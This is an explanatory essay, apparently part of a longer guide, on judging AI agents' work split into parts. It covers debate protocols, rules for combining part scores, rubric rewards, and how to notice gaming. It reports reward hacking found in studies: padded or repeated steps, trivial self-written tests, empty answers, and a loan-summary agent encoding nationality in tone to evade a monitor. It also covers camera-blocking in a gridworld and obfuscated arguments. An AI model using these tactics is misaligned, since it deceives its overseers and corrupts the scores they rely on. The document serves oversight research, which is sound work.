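Arguments fail the stability assumption when one or a few errors can overturn the conclusion, as in mathematical proofs and other long chains of reasoning. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let false arguments through. The prover needs only one stable split, so training encourages it to look for one.

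*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a plain-language account of the first version. In comments on it, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it doesn't solve her original examples. Her problem was how to tell a long honest argument from a long dishonest one, and rejecting both doesn't solve it. She conceded that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have found more stable arguments by using independent lines of evidence.

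Irving acknowledged two further limits in the same discussion. The prover and estimator must have similar knowledge, because a much stronger prover could hide a flaw that only it could find. Systematic bias in the human judge can also make the scheme unsafe. The proof constructs a good estimator from the true answers, which nobody has during training, so it shows that such an estimator exists but not that training will find it. The proven limit on the estimator's computing grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so real debates would need few subclaims per round.

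### Objecting to a fragile split

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The worker splits its claim into parts and gives an answer for each one. The opponent can then either show that ρ is above an agreed limit, in which case the worker loses at once, or pick a part at random and continue the debate there. The rule that combines the parts determines how likely each part is to be picked, so the opponent doesn't need to know which answers are wrong.

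Suppose the worker says that two thirds of 99 published papers support a claim, when a majority don't. At least a sixth of the papers must be misreported, so checking a random paper that the worker says supports the claim exposes a lie about one time in four. If the debate goes through three such rounds, the chance that a single debate exposes the lie is about 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time. Checking everything would take almost a million verdicts. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for every question, not just on average.

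Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a source of verdicts. For the argument that depends on all of its 1,000 separate steps, an overseer who wants to be right 95% of the time needs at least 900 verdicts, however well the AI systems debate. It is therefore practical for an owner to accept a long argument from her agent only if the argument doesn't need every step to hold.

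### Experiments with debate

Nobody has tested prover-estimator debate at scale. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe their study as the first complete trial. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long texts, and larger AI models judged the final subclaims. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the provers' average rewards were mostly near zero or negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%, and the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support.

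Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn in training, though they say their results don't refute the protocol. The limitations they list, including small models and shallow debates, offer a simpler explanation. They also had no set of arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test the protocol's main purpose.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler form of debate with stronger models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early runs without word limits, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length.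 The judge ruled only on the final answer, so the study doesn't show whether it could identify a faulty step.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. An owner who delegates the judging to a weaker AI model can't assume that debate will help it.

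These judges chose between answers, and none had to find the error in a misleading split. The closest evidence is about finished texts. Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original physics debates had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments.

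### Checks for the owner

The theory and these experiments suggest four checks on a split, but nobody appears to have measured how well the checks work together on an agent's real jobs.

Before the owner scores any part, she should test whether sound parts would guarantee a sound whole. She asks how the migration could still fail if all six billing subtasks were sound. She can also ask another agent, and reward it for each failure she finds convincing. This could reveal the clash over dates, or the missing check on who can read the customers' card details. Barnes and Christiano added a similar question to their debates after dishonest debaters made true claims that were misleading when taken together. If the owner can't see why sound parts would make the migration sound, she can require a clearer split, as Li and colleagues' rules allow. This check can miss an omission that nobody thinks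 of, and it doesn't test whether each part is sound.

She should also ask which single part would overturn the conclusion if it were false. If the answer is any of six subtasks, she can check all six. If it is any of 1,000 steps, then even if she is independently 99.9% sure of each one, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. In that case she should ask for overlapping evidence or test the whole system, as in the rehearsal that revealed the lost sales. She could still miss parts that fail together. If nine tests all use sample invoices with the month first, the conclusion would survive the loss of any one test, but a single mistake about dates would invalidate all nine.

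Sampling parts at random can catch a shared mistake like this, provided the owner looks closely enough to notice the sample invoices. She should draw the sample after the agent has committed itself to the list and to an answer for each part, so that it can't prepare only the parts she will see. The number of checks she needs for a 95% chance of finding an error depends on how many parts must be false before the conclusion is:

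| If the conclusion is false | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| One of 1,000 steps is false | 950 |
| At least a tenth of the steps are false | About 29 |
| At least a quarter of the steps are false | About 11 |

Sampling can easily miss a single decisive error, and it never catches conflicts between parts that are each correct. It is also less informative for subtasks on which experts disagree.

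Finally, the owner can ask for a second split from an agent that hasn't seen the first, preferably one built on a different model. If the first agent divided the migration by stage, the second might divide it by type of customer and follow a wholesale invoice through every stage. She should look more closely at anything that appears in only one of the splits. She should also use both splits rather than pick the one that looks better, because the people in the programming experiment who tried to pick the more helpful split did no better than chance.

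If both sets of parts seem sound but lead to opposite conclusions, at least one argument contains a hidden error. As with the two arguments about RSA-2048, she can't locate the error from the contradiction alone. Agreement can mislead her too, because two agents with similar training may overlook the same thing.

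## Combining the part scores into a verdict

Once the owner has scored the six billing subtasks, she has to turn the scores into a decision about the whole migration. If the first five subtasks score 1.0 and the rollback procedure scores 0.2, the verdict depends heavily on how she combines the six scores.

| Rule | Verdict | The rule suits a job in which |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.87 | each part is useful by itself and all matter about equally |
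| Weighted average (rollback counts five times as much as any other subtask) | 0.60 | each part is useful by itself but some matter more |
| Product | 0.20 | every part is necessary and the parts fail independently |
| Minimum | 0.20 | every part is necessary and the weakest one limits the whole |
| Threshold (at least five subtasks score 0.8 or more) | Pass | some parts can stand in for others |
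| Holistic judgement with the six scores in view | Depends on the circumstances | a part's importance depends on things no formula anticipated |

An average would suit six separate sales reports, because five good reports are still useful if the sixth is bad. A threshold would suit six backup copies of the database, since the shop needs only one to survive. When a threshold also sets the worker's pay, it affects how much care he takes. The migration needs all six subtasks, so an average makes it look much better than it is. If the owner judges the migration as a whole, she might still accept it if the old system can run alongside the new one for a month, and reject it if she has to switch over in a single night.

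The product and the minimum agree here only because the other five scores are perfect. If all six subtasks score 0.9, the minimum is 0.9 and the product is 0.53. Which is right depends on what the scores mean. If 0.9 is the probability that a subtask is sound, the product is the probability that all six are sound, as long as faults are independent. That probability rises to 0.9 if the subtasks always fail together, and falls to 0.4 if no two ever fail in the same migration. But if 0.9 is a grade for slightly untidy work, multiplying makes little sense, because six slightly untidy subtasks may add up to a perfectly good migration.

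The minimum is also more sensitive than the average to the owner's mistakes. With the 5% error rate assumed earlier, a perfect migration with six subtasks still averages 0.95, but its minimum is zero about a quarter of the time. With 20 subtasks, this rises to 64%. She should therefore recheck the lowest score before rejecting a migration. If her second look is independent of the first and equally accurate, she will reject only 1.5% of perfect six-subtask migrations.

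### Easy items can hide a missed essential one

AI developers often train models on *rubrics*, checklists of what a good answer should contain. An AI judge marks each item as met or not, and the usual reward is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer that misses a critical item can therefore make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

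An answer can score highly under a weighted sum even if it misses an essential item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential items (weighted 1.0 each in training), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one common pitfall to avoid (0.9). An answer that meets every item except the recommended dose, which is essential, scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81%, without answering the question. Yet the instructions for writing the medical rubrics define an essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid.

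Giving the essential item a larger weight doesn't really solve this. In the billing job, the owner would have to give the rollback procedure 35 times the weight of any other subtask to bring the verdict down to 0.3. With that weight, a job with a perfect rollback procedure and five worthless subtasks would score 0.875. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) accordingly treats the weights and the method of combination as separate choices. It also discusses replacing each yes-or-no verdict with the judge's probability that the item is met. This has a limited effect, because confident judgements are already close to 0 or 1.

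Another option in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to group items that must all hold and count each group as one item. If the payment code fails and the other five subtasks pass, the migration scores 5/6, or 0.83, with equal weights. If the tables, script, records and payment code form a group with the weight of four subtasks, the score drops to 2/6, or 0.33. Scoring those four as a chunk would give the owner the same verdict, but scoring them separately before grouping them also shows her which one to repair.

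### A checklist or a single grade

A judge can also read the whole checklist and give one grade. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with the weighted sum by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, each with its own checklist. GPT-4o-mini either judged each item separately for the weighted sum, or saw all the items with their importance labels and gave the answer a single grade from 1 to 10.

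The single grade gave the strongest results overall. Compared with a model trained on 1-to-10 grades from a judge without a rubric, one trained on the single grade scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on multiple-choice science questions. The researchers found the weighted sum easier to interpret, but said that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune.

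Which items the rubrics included seemed to matter more than how those items were weighted. The trained model's HealthBench score fell from 37.2% to 34.9% when the rubrics contained only essential items. Removing the importance labels but keeping all the items raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, a difference the researchers consider minimal.

These results give only indirect support for a holistic judgement of the migration. The judge saw the criteria but no item scores, whereas the owner would see all six scores. GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement there may reflect answers that suited this judge. The science questions don't have this problem. The researchers tested only these two ways of combining items, so the study doesn't show how a single grade compares with a minimum or with grouped items.

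### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

A poor rule can do more damage in training, because the system learns to exploit it. When researchers use step scores to choose among finished solutions, they typically judge each one by its lowest step score. Standard reinforcement learning instead credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues tested whether this mismatch explains why step scores had worked badly as training rewards.

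They trained a reward model on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected for competition problems, then used it to train three other models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Their rule assigns the lowest score in a solution to the step that received it and to every step before it, and assigns nothing to later steps. The earlier steps share the low score because they led the model into the mistake.

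The researchers take a weighted average of the scores, giving each score r a weight proportional to e^(−r/T). A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. For the six billing scores, T = 0.1, the value the researchers used, gives 0.201, which is almost exactly the minimum. T = 1 gives 0.75, and a very large T gives the unweighted average, 0.87.

These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for one of the three models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

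| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% |
| Step scores, added up | About 30% after 80 rounds |
| Step scores, lowest only | 49.3% |
| Correct final answers | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

When the step scores were added up, training collapsed after 25 rounds. The reward model gave high scores to steps in which the model being trained thought about how to approach a problem. These outweighed the low scores for wrong solution steps, so the model learned to think about problems without solving them. Unlike a minimum, a sum can also grow with every extra step. An owner with a fixed list of six subtasks avoids this growth, but good scores can still compensate for a bad one.

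Taking the lowest score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At about round 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you", which contain no step that the reward model would give a low score. Training stayed stable when the researchers added correct answers for a tenth of the problems.

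That addition helped all three models, but the 53.3% figure probably overstates the gain. Accuracy on one benchmark, AMC23, rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, and without that benchmark the average rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. The researchers also reported results for the best version of each model saved during training. They compared the minimum with a sum of scores for correctness, so the result doesn't count against the safer method described earlier, which adds up changes in the chance of success.

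### Thousands of pass-or-fail items

An average can be more practical when there are many parts and the judge is unreliable, even if the job needs every part. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They worked with an author of each paper to divide the replication into a tree of requirements, splitting them until an expert could check each item in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 such items, about 416 per paper. Each item passes or fails, each branch gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the replication score.

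If the owner added 14 easy items to her six subtasks in a flat list and weighted all 20 equally, the migration would lose 5% of its score for faulty payment code instead of 17%. A tree prevents this because a branch's weight stays the same however many items it contains.

Grading one replication by hand took tens of hours, so the researchers used an AI judge that cost about $66 per submission. Its verdicts were 83% accurate on replications that people had also graded. If it had a 17% chance of wrongly failing each item in a perfect replication, the average score would still be about 83%, high enough to recognise the work as good, but the chance of passing all 416 items would be practically zero.

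The cost is that an intermediate score is hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, scored 21.0%. The items are of three types:

| What the item checks | Number of items |
|---|---|
| The code appears to do what the paper describes | 3,674 |
| The code ran and produced output | 4,076 |
| The results match the paper's | 566 |

An agent can therefore earn credit without reproducing a single result. Starace and colleagues included the first two types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. They also released a cheaper version that checks only the code. For the model o1, scores on this version were a weak guide to scores on the full benchmark, with a correlation of 0.48.

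The trees list prerequisites before the items that depend on them, but don't record which item depends on which. The researchers suggest adding this information in future. The owner could then avoid counting one fault several times. For example, if the table design is wrong, she could leave the script unscored until the agent has repaired the tables. The researchers also note that a more reliable judge wouldn't need the items divided so finely, which would make the list easier to write.

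### Partial credit and full completion

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) scores the same work in both ways. It is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent's score for the task is its credit on them. The *partial score* is the average over all tasks, and *full completion* is the share of tasks with a perfect score. (*RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two formulas.)

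In its best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score, so the unfinished ones contribute the other 34.2, an average credit of 43% across the remaining 79.4% of tasks. When the agent failed, it was therefore usually well short of finishing, even though a partial score above 50% might suggest otherwise. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar gap for its largest model, with a partial score of 53.3% and full completion of 21.2%.

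The two figures also show that successes cluster within tasks. If an agent passed each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints independently with probability 0.548, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million. It would have to pass each independent checkpoint about 94% of the time to complete 20.6% of tasks. Presumably the agent can handle every part of some tasks, while in others one misunderstanding makes it fail many checkpoints.

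A change to an agent can affect full completion but not the partial score. When Claude Opus 4.7 could take several actions at once instead of one at a time, its full completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score went from 49.1% to 48.9%. The rise was about five tasks, so it may be partly luck. Task length also affects the two measures differently. No model in the comparison fully completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

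Partial credit helps show whether an agent is improving, because it distinguishes an agent that misses the last step from one that never starts. The owner needs to know whether the agent completed the whole task to decide if she can switch on the new system without further work. If somebody is available to finish the job, she should also ask how long the repair would take. A score of 0.2 for the rollback procedure matters much less if an engineer can fix the procedure in an afternoon.

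Neither measure covers harm outside the checkpoints, so the benchmark reports safety checks separately. In one case, an agent could upload a program to a shared site but also expose a secret access key stored in the program's files. The owner would do better to reject the work over harm like this than to average it in with the other scores.

### Findings that fail together

Sometimes the part scores are all evidence about one question. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Somebody then has to combine the findings into one estimate of the probability that the new system isn't pursuing a hidden objective. The researchers argue that this estimate can be badly wrong even if each finding is as reliable as reported, because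 the findings may share an assumption.

Suppose three findings are each wrong with probability 0.1. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, the findings share an assumption that is false with probability 0.05, and if it is false, all three are wrong.

| | Independent findings | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| At least two are wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
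| At least one is wrong | 27.1% | 19.2% |

If the findings support the same conclusion and any one of them would be enough, the conclusion is 50 times as likely to lose all its support as it would be if the findings were independent. Adding more findings that share the assumption doesn't help. Ten independent findings would all be wrong once in ten billion cases, but ten that share the assumption would all be wrong at least 5% of the time. Testing the assumption itself would be more useful.

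If the overseer needs every finding to be right, her chances are better when the findings share an assumption, as the last row shows. Treating the six subtasks as independent can therefore make the owner too pessimistic about the migration, because faults with a common cause tend to occur in the same migrations.

Bowkis and colleagues list several sources of shared error. AI agents may share training data and an underlying model, human reviewers may share biases, and studies may use the same methods. Some of these links are easy to find, but a group of findings can be linked even when no two are correlated, so checking them in pairs isn't enough. An overseer could have an agent select a few key findings, which would be easier to combine, but she would then have to trust its selection. The researchers suggest borrowing techniques from forecasting and safety engineering, such as diagrams that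 map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They say existing oversight methods, including debate, don't handle correlated uncertainty satisfactorily.

They also argue that splitting a question doesn't remove the need for difficult judgements. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new system. Experts may disagree about this, and misjudging it could invalidate the whole assessment. The researchers concede that decomposition still helps if people can judge each part more easily than the whole, but say it is an open question how often this is true in safety research. The paper offers arguments but no experiments.

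The combining rule determines how much one disputed score matters. Suppose two engineers give the table design 0.9 and 0.3, and every other subtask scores 1.0. The average is then 0.98 or 0.88, so the disagreement hardly matters. The minimum is 0.9 or 0.3, so the verdict depends entirely on which engineer the owner believes.

### Good engineering in papers that failed

In one study, AI agents wrote research papers that had good parts but weren't good as a whole. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

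The agents did all the engineering: they reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tested a few signals for detecting a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed. Its experiments ran properly, but they couldn't support such a general conclusion. The agent would have scored highly on a list of engineering subtasks, and the fault would have been missed.

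The agents also combined criticism badly. The AI reviewers they used to assess their drafts raised many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents treated all the faults as similarly important and responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the AI reviewers.

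With only two papers, the study can't show how often this happens. The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the failures. Both papers in the main experiment also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone could have got them rejected without a review.

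## Noticing when the worker games the part scores

An AI agent trained on part scores may learn to raise them without improving the job as a whole. It can do this in at least four ways, and each shows up differently in the data.

| What the agent does | In the billing job | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pads the work with easy scored steps | It writes the same simple test forty times | The number of steps changes sharply, or steps repeat |
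| Meets the wording of a criterion but not its purpose | The rollback procedure mentions recent sales but doesn't save them | A stricter judge rejects items that have only recently begun to pass |
| Neglects whatever lies between the scored parts | All six subtasks pass, but the payment code misreads the script's dates | Judges who don't see the list of criteria think the work has got worse |
| Prepares a gain in one step and collects it in a later one | It writes weak tests, then code that only has to pass them | The later score drops when somebody replaces the agent's tests with their own |

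### Padding the work with easy steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried several rewards for training a model on mathematics problems. An AI checker marks each step of a solution and then gives an overall verdict, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. One of the rewards was

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (overall verdict).

Under this formula, a wrong solution with three correct steps out of six earns 0.2. Adding six correct but pointless steps brings it to nine correct out of twelve and raises the reward to 0.3, so training favours the longer solution even though it is still wrong. The main result came from a simpler reward that used only the overall verdict, so extra steps earned nothing by themselves. The model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on known correct answers.

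A worker can also pad its output by repeating itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to criticise answers and rewarded it for matching criticisms that people had written. At first the reward depended only on how many of the human criticisms the model covered, so it produced far too many criticisms. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant ones, but late in training the model began to repeat the same criticism. Its reward for the criticisms rose while its reward for the final judgement fell, and overseers should look for this pattern. In response, the researchers told the AI judge to check for repetition first. Similarly, when *Chart-RVR* (2025) rewarded longer reasoning about charts, some models filled the space with blank lines or identical steps.

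A sudden fall in the number of steps is a warning too. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites cases in which models added unnecessary steps or used very few, without answering more accurately. Cheng and colleagues, who compared minimum with summed step rewards, saw the number of steps collapse in one version of their training. The algorithm subtracted an average score at every step, so a solution with more steps lost more. The model put everything into one enormous step, which left the step-by-step checker with nothing to check separately. Their mixture of step scores and correct answers, which had been stable in the main experiment, also broke down at training step 365 in a run with doubled step scores.

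An overseer who suspects padding can compare a worker's good and bad work. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for a model that earned 3 points whenever its reasoning had at least three lines. On 1,319 grade-school problems, the reasoning averaged 6.47 lines for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Arithmetic appeared in 63% of the lines for right answers and 51% for wrong ones. If the model had been adding empty lines to collect the points, right and wrong answers should have looked alike, or the wrong ones should have been longer. The researchers concluded that the simplest kind of padding was unlikely, but they couldn't rule out subtler kinds.

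### Meeting the wording of a criterion

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model earns credit it doesn't deserve. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One AI judge supplied the training scores, and three stronger judges from different companies marked the answers again at regular intervals. The researchers then calculated what share, by weight, of the rubric items that the training judge had just begun to pass were rejected by all three stronger judges.

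With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. GPT-4o-mini had seemed tolerable before training, when it agreed with the majority of the stronger judges on 83% of the medical items and 76% of the science items. But training steers a model towards whatever the judge passes by mistake, so an overseer can't rely on a test of the judge done before training.

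The wrongly passed items, more than 53,000 in total, fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the item had several requirements and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic.

The judge made the first kind of mistake despite instructions to pass an item only if every requirement was met. Suppose an item in the billing job reads "the rollback procedure restores the old system and keeps all sales made since the switch". A weak judge may pass a procedure that only restores the old system. The owner could make this less likely by splitting the item into two.

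Having three strong judges mark everything again is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also looked for a sign in the model itself. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and measure how likely the model would be to write the same answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)],

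where each term is an average per token. The gap is normally negative. It gets closer to zero as the model learns to write, unprompted, the answers that it would write with the rubric in front of it.

In all four of the main training runs, the gap followed the stronger judges' scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It also peaked within 100 training steps of when those scores did, whereas the training judge's scores rose until the end or close to it. The gap can therefore signal when to stop training, and it takes little compute to measure. Training for too long hurt the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini, which did best on the separate benchmark HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

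*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for other signs, such as rubric scores that diverge from human preferences, or unusual correlations between criteria. For example, if two unrelated criteria start to pass together, one stock paragraph may be satisfying both.

### Neglecting what lies between the parts

A more accurate judge can't make up for something missing from the list. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the medical model's answers before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. When the three stronger judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer to 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer to 78.4% of them. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

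| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The model had improved at what the rubrics rewarded most. About 90% of their weight was on including things in an answer, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% was on avoiding things, such as false statements. After training, the model met 42.5% of the requirements to include something, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the requirements to avoid something, down from 51.6%.

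This imbalance is hard to avoid because an author can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it might mislead. The shop owner's list has the same weakness, since all six subtasks are things the agent must produce rather than harms it must avoid.

The explanation isn't certain, because the researchers found that the changes occurred together but didn't retrain the model on a better-balanced rubric to see whether the decline would disappear. They also used only AI judges and ran each kind of training once.

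### Preparing a gain for a later step

The fourth kind of gaming takes at least two steps that work only together. Suppose the billing agent writes the tests before it adapts the payment code. An AI judge scores the tests for correctness, and the payment code's score is the share of those tests it passes.

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
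| Trivial but correct | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the later scores, so it credits the trivial tests with 1.9 and reinforces them. The owner already scores the tests, but this doesn't help, because training still credits the test-writing step with the code's score.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting off this flow. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and it trains each step on only two things:

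reward for a step = immediate score + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the job. She makes it without seeing what the agent does next. Without any approval, the two sets of tests tie at 0.9, so training no longer favours the trivial ones. If the owner expects the thorough tests to be more useful, she might give them an approval of 0.5 and the trivial ones 0.1, so the thorough tests win 1.4 to 1.0. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look sensible to her in advance.

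An agent trained on the sum of step scores and a final score still learns to combine steps in whatever way earns the highest total. A well-disguised hack can look good at each step and also lead to a high final score.

The approval also mustn't depend on what actually happens after the step. This rules out the earlier method of rewarding each step by the change in the success rate. That method preserves the plan with the highest expected score, and that plan may be a hack if the final score is flawed.

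### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In both, the two methods received the same scores and differed only in whether later scores were used to train earlier steps.

In the first setting, Gemini wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote the program. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

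After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the test used a list that was already in order, and the agent's program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward, but the MONA agents did better on tests that the agents hadn't written.

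In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

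The ordinary agents scored above 0.4 while incurring almost no penalty. They had learned to convey nationality through tone, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents then did much worse, which showed that their decisions had depended on nationality. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the change made no difference to them.

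The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that looked many steps ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole for double the reward. The MONA agent, which looked only one step ahead and relied on approval for the rest, pushed in just one box. A further test started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training made it unlearn this behavior.

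In the loan setting, the researchers also tried basing approval on results. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the outcome served as the summary's approval. The hacking came back because the agent learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks, but some may have come from good plans that the overseer couldn't have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved of it beforehand.

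The loss depends on the quality of the approval. If the approval equals the score an expert could expect to earn from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. When the researchers added noise to the approval in the grid setting, the agent did the task less consistently unless they let it look a few more steps ahead. Looking further ahead tends to improve performance but also makes multi-step hacks more likely.

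MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits inside a single step. In the programming setting, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm within it. If the shop owner put the tests and the payment code in one chunk, the agent could coordinate the two freely, and she would have to be able to notice that herself.

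The evidence comes from small tests that the researchers designed to make hacking possible. Two had only two steps. A fourth setting, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose hacks people might not be able to detect. They didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, and advised developers to monitor those for reward hacking and fix what they found.

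### Keeping some evidence out of the reward

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. An agent that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor and keep the behaviour. Their loan experiment is only limited evidence for this, because the agent still hid nationality in its tone in a run where they had mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it.

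Scoring a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before its answer, can likewise change what it writes there, which may make the reasoning less useful for understanding the model's behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had accidentally scored CoT during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's analysis of the consequences in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with it.

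An overseer therefore needs evidence from outside the agent's training signal to tell whether part scores still reflect the quality of the work. Full checks of whole jobs can provide this evidence, as long as their results don't feed into the agent's reward.

### Auditing a tenth of the jobs

Suppose a software firm uses the billing agent to migrate 200 shops a month and trains it on the part scores. The firm could follow this routine:

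1. Score all six subtasks in every migration.
2. When the agent has finished, pick 20 of the 200 migrations at random.
3. Check those 20 completely, by comparing a month of bills and rehearsing the rollback.
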